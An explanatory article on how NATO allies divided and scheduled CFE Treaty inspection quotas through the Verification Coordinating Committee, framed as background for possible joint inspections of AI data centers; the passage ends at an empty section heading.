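# How NATO allies shared arms inspection quotas through the Verification Coordinating Committee, and what this suggests for joint inspections of AI data centers

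## What is the Verification Coordinating Committee, and what did it coordinate?

The Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC) is the NATO committee through which member states coordinated their inspections under European arms control agreements. NATO set it up in 1990, when its members were about to gain the right to send inspectors to military bases across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The number of inspections was limited, and sixteen allies had a claim on them. Through the committee, the allies decided who would inspect which country and when, and shared what their teams learned. If a future agreement let states inspect one another's AI data centers, a coalition of inspecting states could also have to divide a limited number of inspections among its members.

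### The three agreements

Most of the committee's work came from three agreements. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, capped five kinds of heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members formed a Western group that matched NATO and an Eastern group that matched the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each group could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters (Koulik and Kokoski, *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, 1991). Inspectors could visit the units and depots that held these weapons, watch the surplus being destroyed, and ask to search undeclared sites. NATO's page *Conventional arms control* (May 2026) reports that more than 100,000 weapons were destroyed and almost 6,000 on-site inspections were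 carried out under the treaty. Russia left the treaty in 2023, and the remaining members suspended it.

The Vienna Document is politically binding: states have promised to follow it, but it does not have the force of a treaty. It applies to every participating state of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and it focuses more on openness than on limiting the size of forces. Governments report each year on the structure and size of their forces and give notice of certain military activities. Other states can then inspect an area where military activity may be under way, or make an evaluation visit to check a unit against what its government reported. The inspections grew out of the Stockholm Document of 1986. *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's history of the US inspection agency, describes the older rule (in the passage headed *New National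 Verification Agencies*). A state had only to declare that compliance was in doubt, and the host could not refuse the inspection team. But no host had to accept more than three such inspections a year, and no state could inspect the same country more than once a year.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over all of one another's territory and take images with agreed sensors, up to a fixed number of flights a year. It entered into force in 2002, and by NATO's count its members have since flown more than 1,500 observation missions. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

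### Objects of verification and quotas

Of the three, the CFE Treaty had the most elaborate rules for counting inspections, and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from its *Protocol on Inspection*. The basic item counted is the "object of verification", which is usually a brigade, regiment, air wing, or independent battalion or squadron that holds any of the five kinds of weapons the treaty limits. Storage depots, repair units, training establishments and military airfields also count if such weapons are there permanently or routinely.

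A declared site is a place that contains one or more objects of verification. It includes everything inside the outer boundary, as well as the associated firing ranges and training areas. The difference between site and object mattered to inspectors because several regiments could share one garrison. A team inspecting one regiment could look over the common areas of the whole site, but it had to use another inspection to examine the regiment next door. Koulik and Kokoski report that Soviet officials explained the rule to the Americans this way in autumn 1990.

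Weapons could also be somewhere that no government had declared, so the protocol allows challenge inspections, in which a team asks to search a "specified area" of at most 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart. Naval infantry tanks, for example, counted toward a country's limits, but naval infantry units were not objects of verification, so only a challenge inspection could reach them. The weakness of challenge inspections is that the host may refuse them, whereas it may not refuse an inspection of an object of verification at a declared site. A host that refuses must give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no weapons limited by the treaty. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the US government's commentary, adds that a refused request uses up no quota, and that a state that refused consistently would be open to a charge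 of bad faith.

A passive quota is the number of inspections a state must accept in a given period, and an active quota is the number it may carry out. The protocol sets the passive quota as a percentage of a state's objects of verification, and the percentage changes over the life of the treaty. The last column of the table applies those percentages to the 1,507 objects that the six Eastern states declared in February 1991, according to Koulik and Kokoski. These figures show only the initial scale, since the number of objects changed as armies shrank and states broke up.

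| Period | Passive quota, as a share of objects of verification | Share of those inspections that may be challenge inspections | Eastern group's total on the 1991 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days (baseline validation) | 20 percent | up to 15 percent | about 301 |
| Next three years (reduction) | 10 percent a year | up to 15 percent | about 151 a year |
| Next 120 days (residual level validation) | 20 percent | up to 15 percent | about 301 |
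| All later years (residual period) | 15 percent a year | up to 23 percent | about 226 a year |

The percentages reflect the work inspectors had to do. In the first 120 days they needed to check whether the opening declarations were accurate, and in the second 120-day period they needed to check whether each state had come down to its limits. The rate could be lower during the three years between because inspectors were also watching the destruction of weapons, through inspections that did not count toward the quota and that states could not refuse.

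Challenge inspections count toward the passive quota. If a country has 100 objects of verification on its soil, it must accept 20 inspections in the first 120 days, of which at most three can be challenge inspections. Any challenge inspections that inspectors don't request, or that the host refuses, can be used at declared sites instead. Every state must accept at least one inspection a year of its objects of verification, and every state with territory in the treaty area must accept at least one challenge inspection, subject to the right of refusal.

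A state's quota covers its own forces, wherever in the treaty area it keeps them. The US commentary gives the example of a Soviet Union with 500 objects of verification, 400 of them at home. Its passive quota in the first 120 days is 100, but inspectors can use no more than 80 of these on Soviet territory. They can use the other 20 only on Soviet units in other countries. The treaty's term for a state with forces abroad is "stationing state", and the United States and Canada, which have no territory in the area, were subject to inspection only as stationing states. The protocol has no rule on fractions, and a state with 104 objects would have a quota of 20.8. The Americans took the words "not to exceed" to mean that this should be rounded down to 20.

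NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued at length before settling on objects of verification as the basis for quotas. NATO wanted to calculate quotas from a country's area and the number of treaty-limited weapons there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units, storage sites and training camps. Koulik and Kokoski cite independent estimates that NATO's formula would have produced about 350 inspections a year at NATO facilities and 800 at Warsaw Pact ones. NATO officials objected to the Eastern formula because some states had many sites with few weapons and others had a few sites with many. The Eastern approach largely prevailed. The sides were fairly close on the size of the quota. The head of the Soviet delegation thought inspecting 7 or 8 percent of objects would be enough, though he offered more to meet NATO's concerns, and the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West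 European states, considered 10 percent a year sufficient.

### Why the allies had something to share

Sixteen countries had a claim on the three hundred inspections in four months, and in the reduction years there were only half as many in a whole year. The allies did not divide them equally, but an equal split would have given each country about nine inspections a year in that period. That was enough to see fewer than one in a hundred of the Eastern group's objects of verification, while all sixteen together could see one in ten. A small ally in particular would have to rely on other allies' inspections for most of what it could learn.

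The passive quota was also shared. Poland or the Soviet Union had to accept a certain number of inspections from all the other treaty members combined, with none reserved for Denmark or Italy. Once other members had used up the quota, the host could refuse further inspections, though under the protocol no state has to accept more than half of its passive quota from the same state in a calendar year. Within that limit, allies acting separately would have had good reason to inspect early and to choose the same interesting sites.

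There was also no international inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear material, to divide up the inspections. The CFE Treaty created a Joint Consultative Group where its members discussed how to carry out the treaty, but the inspectors worked for governments. NATO could not act as an inspector either. NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* states that the organisation is not party to any treaty. It helps its members meet their own obligations.

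Each ally therefore built its own inspection service, and the services varied widely in size. The Americans already had the On-Site Inspection Agency, which dated from the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. The American and Soviet agencies had together carried out more than 400 inspections under that treaty by the time the CFE Treaty was signed. Germany opened a verification centre in October 1990 with 65 officers and non-commissioned officers and had 400 two years later. The French unit at Creil, north of Paris, had about 100 people, and the British one settled at slightly fewer. Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy preferred what Harahan and Kuhn call a cadre model, in which a small permanent staff, typically 20 to 30 officers, trained people from the regular forces and called them in for inspections. The same offices also had to receive Eastern inspectors at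 home, and the director of the German centre said this expected workload was the main reason for having one.

The legal basis for sharing is one sentence in Section II, paragraph 24 of the protocol, which makes the allocation of inspections "the responsibility solely of each group of States Parties", apart from a limit on inspections within a group. The same paragraph gives every state the right to inspect any other, but a state may inspect another member of its own group no more than five times a year. These inspections count against the inspected state's passive quota. After the allocation, each state notifies all the others of its active quota, by 15 January in a normal year.

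The paragraph has no formula for the size of a group's active quota or for any member's share. According to the US commentary, this was deliberate, because the negotiators could not agree on a formula and the United States in particular wanted as much freedom as possible in dividing inspections within the Western group. There was also a practical difficulty. Eastern states could inspect one another, and these visits counted against the same passive quotas, so NATO could not know in advance how many inspections would be left. Koulik and Kokoski put the possible number of these visits at 150 a year, with six states each inspecting five neighbours five times, which is about as many as the whole Eastern quota for a reduction year. This is an upper limit that the quotas would have ruled out in practice. Hungary, for example, had 58 objects of verification and had to accept only five inspections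 a year at that stage. The treaty also forbids states to inspect their friends simply to use up the quota.

The Western group held that passive quotas take precedence and that an active quota is closer to a statement of intent. Its members at first notified active quotas that added up to more inspections than the Eastern states were obliged to accept. If every ally had tried to use its full quota, some would have been refused inspections. This gave the group flexibility, but the notified numbers alone could not prevent conflicts between allies, so they needed some further understanding about who would actually inspect. The two accounts differ slightly on whether an ally could hand unused inspections to another. Koulik and Kokoski write that states can transfer parts of their active quota. According to the US commentary, there was no provision for transfers, but nothing prevented a state from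 amending the number it had notified, which has much the same effect in practice.

### The committee and its staff

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, established the VCC in May 1990, six months before the CFE Treaty was signed. Allied governments preferred to cooperate on verification within the existing NATO framework rather than build something new. NATO's web page *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)*, last updated in December 2022, gives the committee's mandate as to "oversee cooperation in inspection co-ordination and data management" and to look for further ways of cooperating. It lists the aims as avoiding "unwanted duplication of national efforts" and using the allies' collective resources efficiently. The committee had no inspectors of its own, and an agreement reached there took effect only when each ally notified its quota and sent its team.

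All member countries had seats on the committee, and the International Military Staff attended to give military advice. According to NATO (1993), it was the only NATO committee at the time whose members came from both foreign and defence ministries. This combination makes sense because soldiers carry out inspections, and inspections affect diplomatic relations with the host country. The committee met in full session and also in working groups and expert groups, where people from the national verification units could take part.

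The committee's chair came from NATO's International Staff, the civilian secretariat in Brussels, so that no ally was in charge of dividing inspections among the others. Necil Nedimoglu was chairman in 1993, and by 1994 he also headed the committee's working staff, the Verification and Implementation Coordination Section. By 2022 the formal chair was the Assistant Secretary General for Political Affairs and Security Policy.

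The allies also shared a verification database called VERITY. The volume of paperwork alone made a shared database desirable, because every December each member of the CFE Treaty told the others how its forces were organised, how many weapons limited by the treaty it held and where, and which objects of verification and declared sites it had. Inspectors at a tank regiment needed the declared figure to compare with their own count, and the next ally to visit would want to know what they had found. By late 1993 NATO was also sharing information from the database with former Warsaw Pact states.

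The committee reported directly to the North Atlantic Council and took guidance from it. A separate body, the High-Level Task Force, handled policy. NATO's *High-Level Task Force on Conventional Arms Control* describes it as a forum, in existence since 1986, where senior officials from capitals decided what the allies wanted from arms control and advised their ministers. The task force considered questions such as whether to keep applying a treaty that another party had stopped observing. The VCC then worked out the practical details, such as how many inspections to plan for and who would lead them.

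### Consensus and silence

The VCC made decisions by consensus, as every NATO committee does. According to NATO, members do not vote but consult until they reach a decision all of them can accept. This rule is a custom and does not appear in the North Atlantic Treaty, the alliance's founding document. *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), treats the rule as a core part of NATO's culture.

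Allies can reach consensus without speaking, through the silence procedure. A chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft stands if no ally objects in writing before then. An ally that objects "breaks silence", and the text normally goes back to the committee for more work. The procedure suits governments that have reservations about a text but do not think it worth contesting, since they can let the deadline pass without endorsing it aloud.

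A leaked American cable shows both methods at work in a single meeting. US Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007) reports to Washington on a session of 19 December 2007, a week after Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty. Germany suggested postponing the allocation of inspections in Russia, because there were no new Russian data and nobody knew whether Russia would admit a team. The chair answered that the High-Level Task Force had decided to carry on with the treaty for the time being, and that allocating the inspections was consistent with this decision. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey supported the chair. Germany then said that it was not opposed and had raised the matter only for practical reasons, and the committee went ahead using the previous year's figures. The committee did not take a vote, and Germany, finding itself alone, chose not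 to block the decision, though it could have.

The committee used the silence procedure for a more technical matter, a paper on what the term "inspection site" means. Romania had proposed new wording. The United States objected that it would let the diagram of a site, which the host country draws, determine the extent of the site, whereas the treaty requires the diagram to follow the site. If the diagram determined the site, a host could shrink the area open to inspectors by drawing a smaller diagram. Romania agreed to return to the earlier text, and no other ally objected. The staff were to reissue the paper under silence until 31 January, which gave capitals six weeks to raise any other objections.

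The consensus rule prevented a majority from voting a small ally out of its share of inspections, which must have made it easier for the allies to hand the matter to a committee. It also allowed one determined government to hold up the schedule for the rest. If the allies had failed to agree, each would still have had a right to inspect under the treaty, but they would have had no common plan for using it. This was presumably a strong incentive to settle.

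### The committee in 2026

NATO now describes the VCC as a former committee. At the end of 2022, its page on the VCC still called it the principal body for decisions on carrying out and verifying conventional arms control. The May 2026 page on conventional arms control lists it among "previous committees" whose work the Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Committee (ADNC) has combined. The two committees seem to have coexisted for a while, because NATO (2022) mentions an ADNC meeting in July of that year.

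Some allies were wary of such a body from the start. The Arms Control Association's *NATO agrees on new arms control body* recounts the negotiations over what appears to be the same committee. Germany wanted a permanent forum with a broad mandate, while France wanted one of limited duration. Turkey feared that the new body would weaken the High-Level Task Force. The 2026 list of previous committees includes both the task force and the VCC.

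## How were CFE inspections and their costs divided among the allies?

The VCC started from a simple principle: an ally that had to receive many inspections could also carry out many. Harahan and Kuhn describe the calculation. The committee took an ally's passive quota and divided it by the passive quotas of all sixteen NATO members together. It then multiplied that fraction by the number of inspections the Eastern group had to accept:

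active quota = (ally's passive quota ÷ NATO's total passive quota) × Eastern group's total passive quota

Within any one period, every state's passive quota was the same percentage of its objects of verification, so an ally's share of NATO's total passive quota matched its share of NATO's objects of verification, apart from rounding. An ally with a tenth of those objects was due a tenth of the inspections in the East.

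The allies had 251 inspections to divide for the baseline period, the first 120 days after the treaty took effect on 17 July 1992. The United States accounted for 8 percent of NATO's passive quota, so a proportional share would have been about 20 inspections. The VCC gave it 45, or about 18 percent.

Harahan and Kuhn do not report what the other fifteen allies received. The table shows what the formula alone would have given them, based on the objects of verification that Koulik and Kokoski list for February 1991. The results are approximate because the numbers changed before the treaty took effect. The American share on these figures is nearly 9 percent, or 22 inspections instead of 20.

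| Ally | Objects of verification, February 1991 | Share of NATO total | Share of 251 inspections under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 470 | 24.7% | 62 |
| France | 236 | 12.4% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 11.8% | 30 |
| Italy | 190 | 10.0% | 25 |
| United States | 169 | 8.9% | 22 |
| Turkey | 150 | 7.9% | 20 |
| Spain | 94 | 4.9% | 12 |
| Netherlands | 88 | 4.6% | 12 |
| Denmark | 64 | 3.4% | 8 |
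| Greece | 61 | 3.2% | 8 |
| Norway | 59 | 3.1% | 8 |
| Belgium | 50 | 2.6% | 7 |
| Portugal | 28 | 1.5% | 4 |
| Canada | 13 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.1% | less than 1 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Under the formula, Germany would have led a quarter of all NATO inspections, and Iceland, which had no objects of verification, would have led none. The United States and Canada would have led few, because the formula counted only their units in Europe.

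### The American claim

The United States asked for more inspections than the formula allowed, which led to a "heated debate" in the committee, according to Harahan and Kuhn. The Americans argued that objects of verification were a poor measure of what they contributed to NATO. They also had years of practice from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the money and transport to carry out many inspections. The Europeans answered that the United States was one of sixteen allies. The treaty concerned the security of their own continent, and they wanted to take part in checking compliance.

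The first American argument was stronger than the count of objects alone suggests. According to the US commentary on the protocol, American forces were in eight treaty countries at the time. The United States had to provide a liaison officer whenever an Eastern team entered a country where it used military premises, even if the team never went near them. Harahan and Kuhn describe six American liaison teams on standby in Germany at the start of the baseline period, with others in Italy, Turkey, Spain and the United Kingdom. This work did not raise the American passive quota, so it earned the United States no inspections under the formula.

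Germany could have made a similar complaint. An inspection of an American base in Germany counted against the American quota, although German escorts were responsible for the visiting team until it reached the base and again after it left. Of the 23 inspections that Eastern teams made of American forces in the baseline period, 21 were in Germany. The protocol limits the share of inspections that can go to a foreign army stationed in a host country. If a quarter of the objects of verification in Germany are American, inspectors may use no more than a quarter of their declared-site inspections there on American units. According to the US commentary, this rule was meant to stop a state such as the Soviet Union from using all its inspections in Germany on the Americans.

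The Europeans objected partly because the total number of inspections was fixed, so each extra inspection for the United States meant one fewer for another ally. The United States received 25 more than its share under the formula, which left the other fifteen allies with 206 inspections instead of 231, a cut of about 11 percent.

Some of those allies were willing to give up inspections. A few had so few objects of verification that they set up only a small office with a handful of treaty experts instead of an inspection agency, and they did not want to pay for their own teams. They handed inspections to the United States on condition that their inspectors could join the American teams that carried them out. This was easy to arrange because, under the protocol, an inspector on any member's accepted list may serve on another member's team. The small allies still saw some Eastern bases first-hand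 without having to organise and lead missions.

This trade probably does not account for all 25 extra inspections. Canada and Belgium had small shares in the table but sent out their own teams. Without them, Denmark, Greece, Norway, Portugal and Luxembourg would have had to give up almost all of the roughly 28 inspections the formula gave them. Inspectors from the Netherlands, France, Germany, Denmark, Spain, the United Kingdom and Italy joined 22 of the American baseline inspections, and most of these countries had substantial formula shares. This suggests that some of the larger allies probably accepted less than their share as well, and Germany had the most to give.

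The United States used nearly all of the inspection quota it had won. Harahan and Kuhn count 44 American inspections in nine countries, all but one at declared sites. The Americans cancelled the forty-fifth, planned for Georgia, because of civil unrest.

The value of an ally's inspections depended on which countries it could visit as well as how many inspections it had. More allies wanted to go to Russia than to any other Eastern state, so the committee's staff also had to divide the countries among the allies. The staff assigned each ally a country for each of its three-day slots, and the ally chose which object of verification to inspect there. The aim was to give every ally some chance to inspect in the countries that mattered to it. The Americans went to Russia more often than anywhere else.

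Almost everything known about this bargain comes from the American side. Harahan was the official historian of the US inspection agency, and the account he wrote with Kuhn covers the European case in two sentences. Its notes on quotas and scheduling cite a 1994 speech by Necil Nedimoglu, the head of the committee's staff, and an agency briefing paper from the last day of the baseline period. The totals are therefore probably sound, but the other allies' reasons for agreeing are less certain.

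### Half a host's quota

The *Protocol on Inspection* lets a host limit any one state to half of the host's passive quota, so the VCC could not have given one ally unlimited inspections in a country. Hungary, with 58 objects of verification, had a baseline quota of 11 and could therefore refuse any one country a sixth inspection.

This rule mattered more to the Eastern group. Because a state could use no more than half of each host's quota, it could use no more than half of the total, whatever its own group allotted it. The Soviet Union had about 60 percent of the Eastern group's objects of verification. A formula like NATO's would have given it about 60 percent of the group's inspections, some of which it could not have used unless NATO hosts chose to admit the extra teams. It notified only 50 percent. The US commentary says that the rule mainly limited how heavily the Soviet Union could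 inspect individual NATO states. For example, Denmark had to accept 12 baseline inspections on the 1991 figures, but the Soviet Union could insist on only six.

Within NATO, even Germany's one-quarter share under the formula was well below the ceiling. But the ceiling did little to protect small allies, because two states together could still use up a host's quota and leave no inspections for the other fourteen. A small ally's share therefore depended on the division agreed in the committee.

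The limit applies to a calendar year, but quotas run for the treaty's own periods. The baseline period ended in mid-November 1992 and the first reduction year began immediately, so 1992 included all of one quota period and the first weeks of another. The limit is half of a quota, but the protocol does not specify which one. The US commentary described this problem before the treaty took effect and suggested that the Joint Consultative Group might have to deal with it.

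### Who paid for an inspection

The protocol covers only travel costs, requiring the inspecting state to pay for its team's journey to the point of entry, usually an airport, and back home. The treaty's members agreed how to divide the remaining costs in December 1991, in *Distribution of Costs of Inspections Between or Among States Parties* (1991).

The host pays for the inspection team from its arrival at the point of entry until its departure. It must provide suitable accommodation, work space, emergency medical care and three meals a day, one of which should be hot. The inspecting state pays for fuel and servicing for its aircraft, for the use of any vehicles of its own, and for any services it requests beyond those the treaty requires. The host may charge no more than the commercial rate for the fuel and vehicles. Hosts were to send itemised accounts four months after the treaty took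 effect and once a year after that. A state that owed money had 60 days to pay, unless it disputed the bill.

Inspections of weapons destruction had no quota, so without a limit on the host's costs, a poor country with many tanks to destroy might have had to feed and house foreign inspectors for months. Under a special rule, the host therefore covered only seven days of inspection at each site per reporting period, the time in which it planned to destroy a particular batch of weapons. Beyond that allowance, the inspecting states owed 50 ECU (the European accounting unit that preceded the euro) per inspector per day, and they split the bill according to how many inspector-days each had used. For example, a host with two sites and four reporting periods at each would cover 56 days. If teams of five stayed for 60 days in all, their governments would owe 1,000 ECU for the four extra days.

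Under these rules a state could save money by inspecting several places on one trip, since it paid for the flight and the host paid for the stay. The protocol allows a team 48 hours in the country for its first inspection and 36 hours for each one after that, up to a total of ten days, which is enough for six inspections. Russia used this allowance to inspect ten American sites in two trips. The Americans made 33 trips for their 44 inspections, and would have needed only nine at the Russian rate of five inspections a trip.

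The difference was largely due to NATO's timetable. Two inspections in one country could take up to 84 hours under the treaty, but a three-day slot lasted only 72. An American team that wanted to inspect a second site had to hurry, and it could not inspect a third unless it had two slots in a row, as sometimes happened late in the baseline period. One cost of coordination was therefore additional flights. The United States could presumably afford these more easily than Portugal or Greece could, and they gave small allies another reason to prefer a seat on another country's aircraft.

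Money also seems to have affected how many inspections the Eastern states carried out. By August 1992 they were falling behind their quotas, and the teams they sent visited several sites on each trip. Based on the 1991 figures, American forces were subject to 33 baseline inspections, but they received 23. The Americans responded by withdrawing some of their liaison teams in September.

### The national verification units

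An ally that wanted to lead inspections needed people who knew the treaty, could recognise Soviet equipment and preferably spoke Russian. The table shows how six allies staffed their units and formed their teams, based on *New National Verification Agencies* and Harahan and Kuhn's survey of the European inspectorates.

| Ally | Permanent staff | How the ally formed its teams |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 65 in October 1990, 400 by July 1992 | Separate agency; each team trained together and specialised in one country or group of countries |
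| France | About 100 | Separate agency; fixed teams with their own leader, deputy, linguists and inspectors |
| United Kingdom | 120 at first, later just under 100 | Separate agency; full-time inspection and escort teams |
| Belgium | Small unit on the cadre model, typically 20 to 30 officers | The unit led every team, and the armed forces supplied additional inspectors |
| Netherlands | About 16 to 18 | Senior officers from the services led teams drawn from some 110 to 120 trained people |
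| Italy | Small unit on the cadre model | About 250 people took the initial course and returned to their military units until needed |

Only some of the German centre's 400 staff were available to inspect bases in the East. In March 1991 the centre took over the former East German verification agency, which became a branch office with 140 people. Their task was to supervise the destruction of weapons in eastern Germany and to escort Eastern inspectors. The centre was also preparing for the Vienna Document and Open Skies.

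Language training took the longest. According to *Final Preparations*, Germany had chosen all its CFE team leaders by December 1989, eleven months before the treaty was signed, and they spent nine months learning Russian. A Dutch official estimated that it took about a year and a half to reach the required standard. Britain had a head start because many of its first inspectors had served in the military liaison mission in Berlin or worked as interpreters there. Belgium enrolled ten lieutenant colonels in an intensive course, and officers from the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the Belgian training. Luxembourg had two objects of verification, so a national course would have been hard to justify.

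These arrangements suited different workloads. Full-time German, French and British inspectors could gain experience quickly, but their governments had to employ them all year. The Dutch and Italian approach cost less when there were few inspections, but it required refresher training. Italian inspectors returned to the agency for a couple of days before a mission. Italy also kept one team on duty around the clock in case Eastern inspectors announced a visit.

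Some of this capacity has remained since Russia stopped participating in the treaty. The Bundeswehr Verification Center's *International Course Schedule 2026* lists an international on-site inspection course, still based on the CFE Treaty, for 16 to 27 March 2026.

### The division in December 2007

Fifteen years after the baseline period, more allies were sharing far fewer inspections. Poland, Romania and other former Warsaw Pact states, which NATO teams had once inspected, now belonged to NATO and claimed a share of the inspections. The cable from the US Mission to NATO on the meeting of 19 December 2007 shows how the committee then divided inspections in the treaty's remaining non-NATO members. The committee handled Russia separately and provisionally.

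The chair proposed one inspection for each ally and planned to distribute the remaining eight among nine larger members: France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Romania, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. When someone noticed that this was one inspection too few, the chair proposed leaving out Romania because it had the smallest entitlement of the nine on a "step-chart" that the allies had agreed on earlier. No ally objected.

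The cable does not describe the step-chart further. It appears to have been a table that fixed each ally's number of inspections and so showed who should lose one if the total fell short. Such a table is useful in a committee that works by consensus. Romania could have blocked the decision, but only by reopening a ranking it had already accepted.

Twenty-two of NATO's 26 members belonged to the CFE Treaty in 2007. If each was allotted one inspection and eight were allotted a second, there were 30 to divide. On that count, the American share was two, or about 7 percent, compared with 18 percent in 1992. The list of what the Americans received at the meeting is consistent with this, since it has exactly two ordinary inspections outside Russia, one in Azerbaijan and one in Ukraine.

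The allies then bid for two further kinds of inspection. "Bid" probably means that they put in claims, since nothing in the cable suggests an auction.

Supplementary inspections came from a dispute about the treaty's flanks, the northern and southern edges of Europe, where the treaty set separate limits on weapons. In 1996 the members relaxed the flank limits that applied to Russia, and in return Russia agreed to inspections in the affected areas beyond its normal quota. The United States obtained two supplementary inspections in Russia and two ordinary ones at objects of verification "eligible for supplementary inspections". It could take up to four more supplementary inspections if no other ally wanted them.

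The United States obtained one of the three paid inspections available in Ukraine. The cable lists it separately from the American "quota inspection" there, so it evidently did not count toward the number Ukraine had to accept. "Paid" most likely means that Ukraine admitted extra teams if the inspecting state covered the costs a host normally bears. The treaty allows a state to accept more inspections than its passive quota requires.

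### Exposure, capacity and bargaining

The formula tied the number of inspections an ally led to the number it was liable to receive. On the 1991 figures, the NATO states together were liable to receive about 380 baseline inspections and had 251 to carry out, so under the formula every ally would have led about two inspections for every three it was liable to receive. The United States, which has the best-documented record, was allotted 45 and was liable to receive 33, or about four for every three. In its case, the allies plainly used the formula as a starting point and were prepared to depart far from it.

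Among the European allies, capacity to inspect is harder to separate from exposure to inspection. Germany had the most objects of verification and built the largest inspection unit, and France and Britain came next on both counts. Allocating inspections by number of trained inspectors might therefore have produced a result similar to the formula's. The two measures diverged for the United States, which had a moderate number of units in Europe but an experienced agency and ample transport. They also diverged for small states that were entitled to some inspections but did not want to build a team.

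Capacity was only one factor in the result. If the allies had given inspections to whoever could carry them out most easily, the United States could have taken many more than 45. Its partners insisted on inspecting for themselves, and several spent years training people to do so. The allies reached the final figure through what Harahan and Kuhn describe as "much haggling and bargaining". They started from the formula and departed from it mainly because of American resources. As part of the deal, the United States gave its allies places on American teams.

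Later American figures suggest that the advantage lasted for some time. Harahan and Kuhn record that the United States led 18, 17 and 15 inspections under the quotas in the three reduction years, while Eastern teams inspected American forces 9, 9 and 7 times. The United States was still carrying out about twice as many inspections as it received. Part of this gap may be due to Eastern states leaving quotas unused, so these figures are weaker evidence of a favourable allocation than the baseline figures.

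By 2007 the allies were dividing inspections more equally, at least outside Russia. A state such as Iceland, which would have received none under the original formula, could now claim one, and no ally received more than two ordinary inspections. There were about 30 inspections for 22 allies, so a strictly proportional division would have left some with none. Giving each ally one used nearly three quarters of the total before any were allocated by size.

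Even the second inspections may not have followed exposure closely. Greece was on the list of larger members while Spain and the Netherlands were not, although both had more objects of verification than Greece in 1991. Greece may have overtaken them in the intervening years, or the step-chart may have reflected some other bargain. Capacity mattered most for the inspections left over at the end. The paid visits went to allies willing to pay the extra cost, and the United States could take the four supplementary inspections in Russia if no other ally volunteered.

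## How did the timetable keep allied teams from colliding?

The allies had 120 days to carry out the 251 baseline inspections they had divided among themselves. The treaty let each host limit the number of teams it received at once, so the allies also had to agree on dates. The VCC's staff drew up the timetable, a task the allies called deconfliction.

### Limits on simultaneous inspections

The *Protocol on Inspection* allows only one team to inspect a site at a time. A country has to accept up to two teams at once, or 2 percent of the inspections it is due in that period, whichever is greater. The percentage matters only if a country is due more than 100 inspections. With 150 due, it would have to accept up to three teams. According to the US commentary, the percentage was expected to affect only the Soviet Union and possibly Germany. The Soviet Union had broken up by the time the treaty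 took effect, and Harahan and Kuhn describe the 1992 limit simply as two teams per country.

The same limit applies to each state's own forces, wherever they are, so the United States did not have to receive more than two teams at a time across all its bases in Europe. A team has at most nine inspectors and can divide into three groups, but when two teams are inspecting in the same country, only one can form three groups and the other is limited to two. Two allies inspecting in Poland at the same time would have had to agree on which of them could form three.

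These limits cover teams carrying out inspections. According to the US commentary, other teams can be in the country at the same time, waiting at the airport or preparing to leave.

If too many teams arrived, the host could not refuse the extra inspection of a declared site, but it could delay that inspection until another team had finished. If the visiting team had already named the site it wanted to see, the delay would give the host more time to prepare, so the allies could lose some of the surprise.

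Under the treaty, an inspecting state has to give at least 36 hours' notice, and the host has to send copies to all the other members. The notice gives the arrival time, the point of entry and the inspectors' names, but not the site, so two allies could have read each other's notices without learning that they had chosen the same regiment.

### Three-day slots

The staff's timetable divided the 120 days into 40 three-day slots, so the allies had to carry out about six inspections per slot across the entire East. Harahan and Kuhn's notes list twelve Eastern countries in the American filing system for inspection reports. With two teams in each country, NATO could have had 24 teams working at once, four times as many as it needed.

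Scheduling was difficult because the allies did not want to spread their inspections evenly. If each team inspected one site per slot, Russia had room for 80 inspections in the baseline period. Some of those inspections might go to other Eastern states, which did not follow NATO's timetable. In smaller countries, the quota was the tighter limit. Hungary's 11 baseline inspections came to about one every 11 days, and without a timetable the allies could have used them all in the first few weeks.

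Russia was probably the most popular choice because of the size of its forces. It had inherited the largest share of the Soviet Union's objects of verification. NATO had spent four decades preparing to defend itself against the Soviet army, so even an ally with only a few inspections had reason to want one in Russia. After Russian escorts began keeping American inspectors out of parts of some bases in August 1992, the allies also sent more teams to see whether Russia would change its practice.

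The staff could keep the number of teams in Russia within the limit by assigning countries. But each ally still chose its own site, so two teams in Russia at the same time could choose the same one. Harahan and Kuhn's *Declared Site Access* describes how this nearly caused trouble at Naro-Fominsk in October 1992. An American team was inspecting a motorised rifle regiment there when a French team announced from the point of entry that it would inspect another unit at the same installation. The Russian general in charge, Sergey Tsygankov, at first wanted to refuse the French inspection because the Americans were already there.

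He changed his mind because Russia had redrawn its site diagrams that summer. Each regiment now counted as a separate declared site, and the French had not asked for the regiment that the Americans were inspecting. The Americans had been arguing that the new diagrams broke the treaty and that an installation like this was a single declared site. If Russia had accepted that argument, the general might have had better grounds for making the French wait.

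Even then, the answer would have depended on what "site" meant. Harahan and Kuhn read the rule as one team per declared site. According to the US commentary, an inspection site is the place where one inspection takes place, so a declared site with several regiments can contain several inspection sites. Under the commentary's definition, the French could have inspected whichever side's diagram was used.

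The overlap at Naro-Fominsk may have been deliberate. The French team included Jan Karcz, an American officer who had led an inspection a month earlier to challenge the Russian diagrams, and the allies were using repeated visits to press that challenge. But even after the baseline period, the allies had evidently not settled how to keep teams apart at individual sites. In January 1993 an officer of the US inspection agency wrote a background paper on "NATO Inspection Window/Site Deconfliction".

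### What the slots cost

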